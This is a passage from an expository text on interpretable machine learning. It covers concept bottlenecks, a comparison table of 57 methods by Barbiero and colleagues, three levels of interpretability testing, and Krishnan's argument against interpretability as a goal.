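A concept bottleneck can label every concept correctly and still break this condition. Beds and lamps often appear in the same photographs, so the unit for "bed" may also carry information about lamps. Concept whitening separates the concepts by removing the correlations between them and aligning each with its own unit. But it leaves some units unconstrained, and it needs example images for every concept, so constraining every unit in a layer of 500 would require examples of 500 concepts. When Rudin, Chen and colleagues wrote, the available methods could separate concepts in at most one layer of a network.

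Success is harder to measure in the sixth challenge. With photographs, researchers can withhold the labels of familiar objects and check whether the network discovers those objects. In materials science, even experts often don't know which patterns a network should find.

### Scoring 57 methods

The most detailed of the five schemes is a table in which Barbiero and colleagues compare 57 methods, including their own. Three columns cover the symmetries, which require that each concept has the same meaning in the model as it does for the user, that the output depends only on the concepts, and that the model combines them in a form the user can handle. The other three cover expressivity (whether the method can fit any pattern), isolation and consistency. In the extract below, "yes" means that the architecture guarantees the property, and "partly" usually means that training encourages it. "No"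 stands for a cross, which the table's key defines as "not considered".

| Method | Shared meaning | Only concepts | Manageable form | Expressivity | Isolation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Decision tree | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Optimal sparse tree | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| SHAP | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
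| Concept bottleneck | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Barbiero and colleagues' model | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

A decision tree and SHAP get the same marks, although most classification schemes put them in opposite categories. An optimal sparse tree does slightly worse than SHAP.

Barbiero and colleagues argue that linear models and trees rely on the assumption that their inputs are already concepts the user understands. The methods do not ensure this, and it is false for pixels. The other two symmetries are defined in terms of concepts, so they fail as well. A tree that depends only on pixels doesn't depend only on concepts, and the user cannot reason with a short formula made of meaningless inputs.

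This judgement is sound for methods but a poor guide to finished models. A lender could use logistic regression with three anonymous scores. But the loan formula uses late payments, debt and years at an address, and if the lender and its clerks agree on what these mean, the formula satisfies all three symmetries. The last step of a concept bottleneck is often a weighted sum of this kind. The same arithmetic therefore gets crosses when people record the concepts and ticks when a neural network estimates them, even though the network is more likely to get them wrong. The marks for isolation are also odd, because a concept bottleneck presumably passes for having no residual, and a linear model has none either.

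The table is more useful for finding gaps. No listed method builds shared meaning into its architecture, although researchers know how to build in the other two symmetries. The usual substitute is to train the network to match people's scores, which works badly if those scores are noisy or incomplete. Some models that compare an image with stored examples let people look at the examples after training and decide what a concept means.

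The gap is wider in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of trained networks and accounts for 22 of the 57 methods. Many of these methods discover concepts without labels, so people have to work out afterwards what each one means. A new version of the network may contain quite different concepts, in which case people have to repeat this work.

Barbiero and colleagues' own model, ICRM, has the best row in the table, which is expected because the columns come from the theory they used to design it. Its mark for depending only on concepts is also doubtful, because the model has a residual.

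There is some evidence that the columns matter. In an experiment on small language models, researchers changed the value of a concept and measured how much the predicted next word changed. With an unconstrained residual, the effect was about a third of that in a strict bottleneck. ICRM's effect was about twice that of the unconstrained residual. But a design modelled on Steerling-8B, a large language model that works through named concepts, had the weakest effect, even though it has better marks than the unconstrained model. This last comparison isn't entirely fair, because changing a concept in that design means altering an earlier part of the network.

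The table also has no column for size. Steerling-8B gets full marks for manageable form, but it takes about 500 concepts to account for nearly all of a prediction. Barbiero and colleagues admit that this is too many for a person to inspect easily.

### Three levels of testing

A place in a scheme doesn't show that a method works for its users. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), divided tests into three levels, which Schwalbe and Finzel use to sort the measures in the literature:

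- **Functionally grounded** tests involve no people. They measure properties such as a tree's depth, or how closely an explanation matches its black box.
- **Human-grounded** tests ask people to do a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from a worksheet.
- **Application-grounded** tests put the real users to work on the real task, for example to see whether doctors diagnose better with the system than without it.

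Tests that don't involve people are inexpensive to run, but their measures can conflict. An explanation should stay much the same when the input changes slightly, but it should change when the model's output changes a lot, and a slight change in the input can cause a large change in the output. Simplified tasks save experts' expensive time, but success at them may not carry over to the real job, as the apartment experiments suggested.

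Barbiero and colleagues ask instead what would refute a claim. A calculation can refute the claim that a model satisfies a symmetry. A benchmark result can refute the claim that models with a certain restriction can't solve a task. Only a user study can refute the claim that people can predict how a model will behave on new cases. Applied to the four requirements that most lists share, this gives a rough division of labour:

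| Requirement | What a computer can check | What only people can show |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful inputs | Whether the model ranks cases as the user did | Whether users agree on what a concept means |
| Restricted form | Whether the model is additive or monotonic, and how many terms it has | Whether these users can reason with that form |
| A whole that people can follow | The number of leaves, or of steps per prediction | Whether users can work out new predictions in reasonable time |
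| Understood training | Whether the result is the best in its class | Very little |

### Is interpretability the right target?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination. Researchers who treat interpretability as the problem to solve overlook other ways to achieve those ends. A lender worried about discrimination, for example, could compare refusal and error rates across groups without understanding the model. Krishnan also thinks the term is too vague for anyone to verify that a technical definition captures it.

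Lipton would accept much of this and suggests that better loss functions could sometimes reduce the need for interpretability. But a lender can test only for problems it has thought of, and reading a model can reveal others, as it did in the asthma case. Krishnan's argument is therefore strongest where people can say in advance what they want and measure it.

Other critics want to keep studying interpretability but judge it by results. As Barbiero and colleagues report, Nanda and colleagues (2025) want researchers in mechanistic interpretability to choose methods that help solve the problems blocking safe artificial general intelligence. Orgad and colleagues (2026) want "actionability", defined by concreteness and validation, to be a core criterion. Barbiero and colleagues sympathise, but reply that neither group explains how to design a model that people can act on. They argue that their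 own constraints can go directly into an architecture or a loss.

That reply doesn't answer the objection, because a model can satisfy every constraint and still help nobody. Conversely, LIME is marked as failing all three symmetries, yet it helped volunteers improve a faulty text classifier.

Organising the field by usefulness also has a drawback, because a method's usefulness changes with the task. SHAP, for example, is more useful to a developer looking for faults than to a loan applicant. Such a scheme would need a separate entry for each task and an expensive test with real users for each entry. Formal requirements can at least reduce the number of methods that need such a test.
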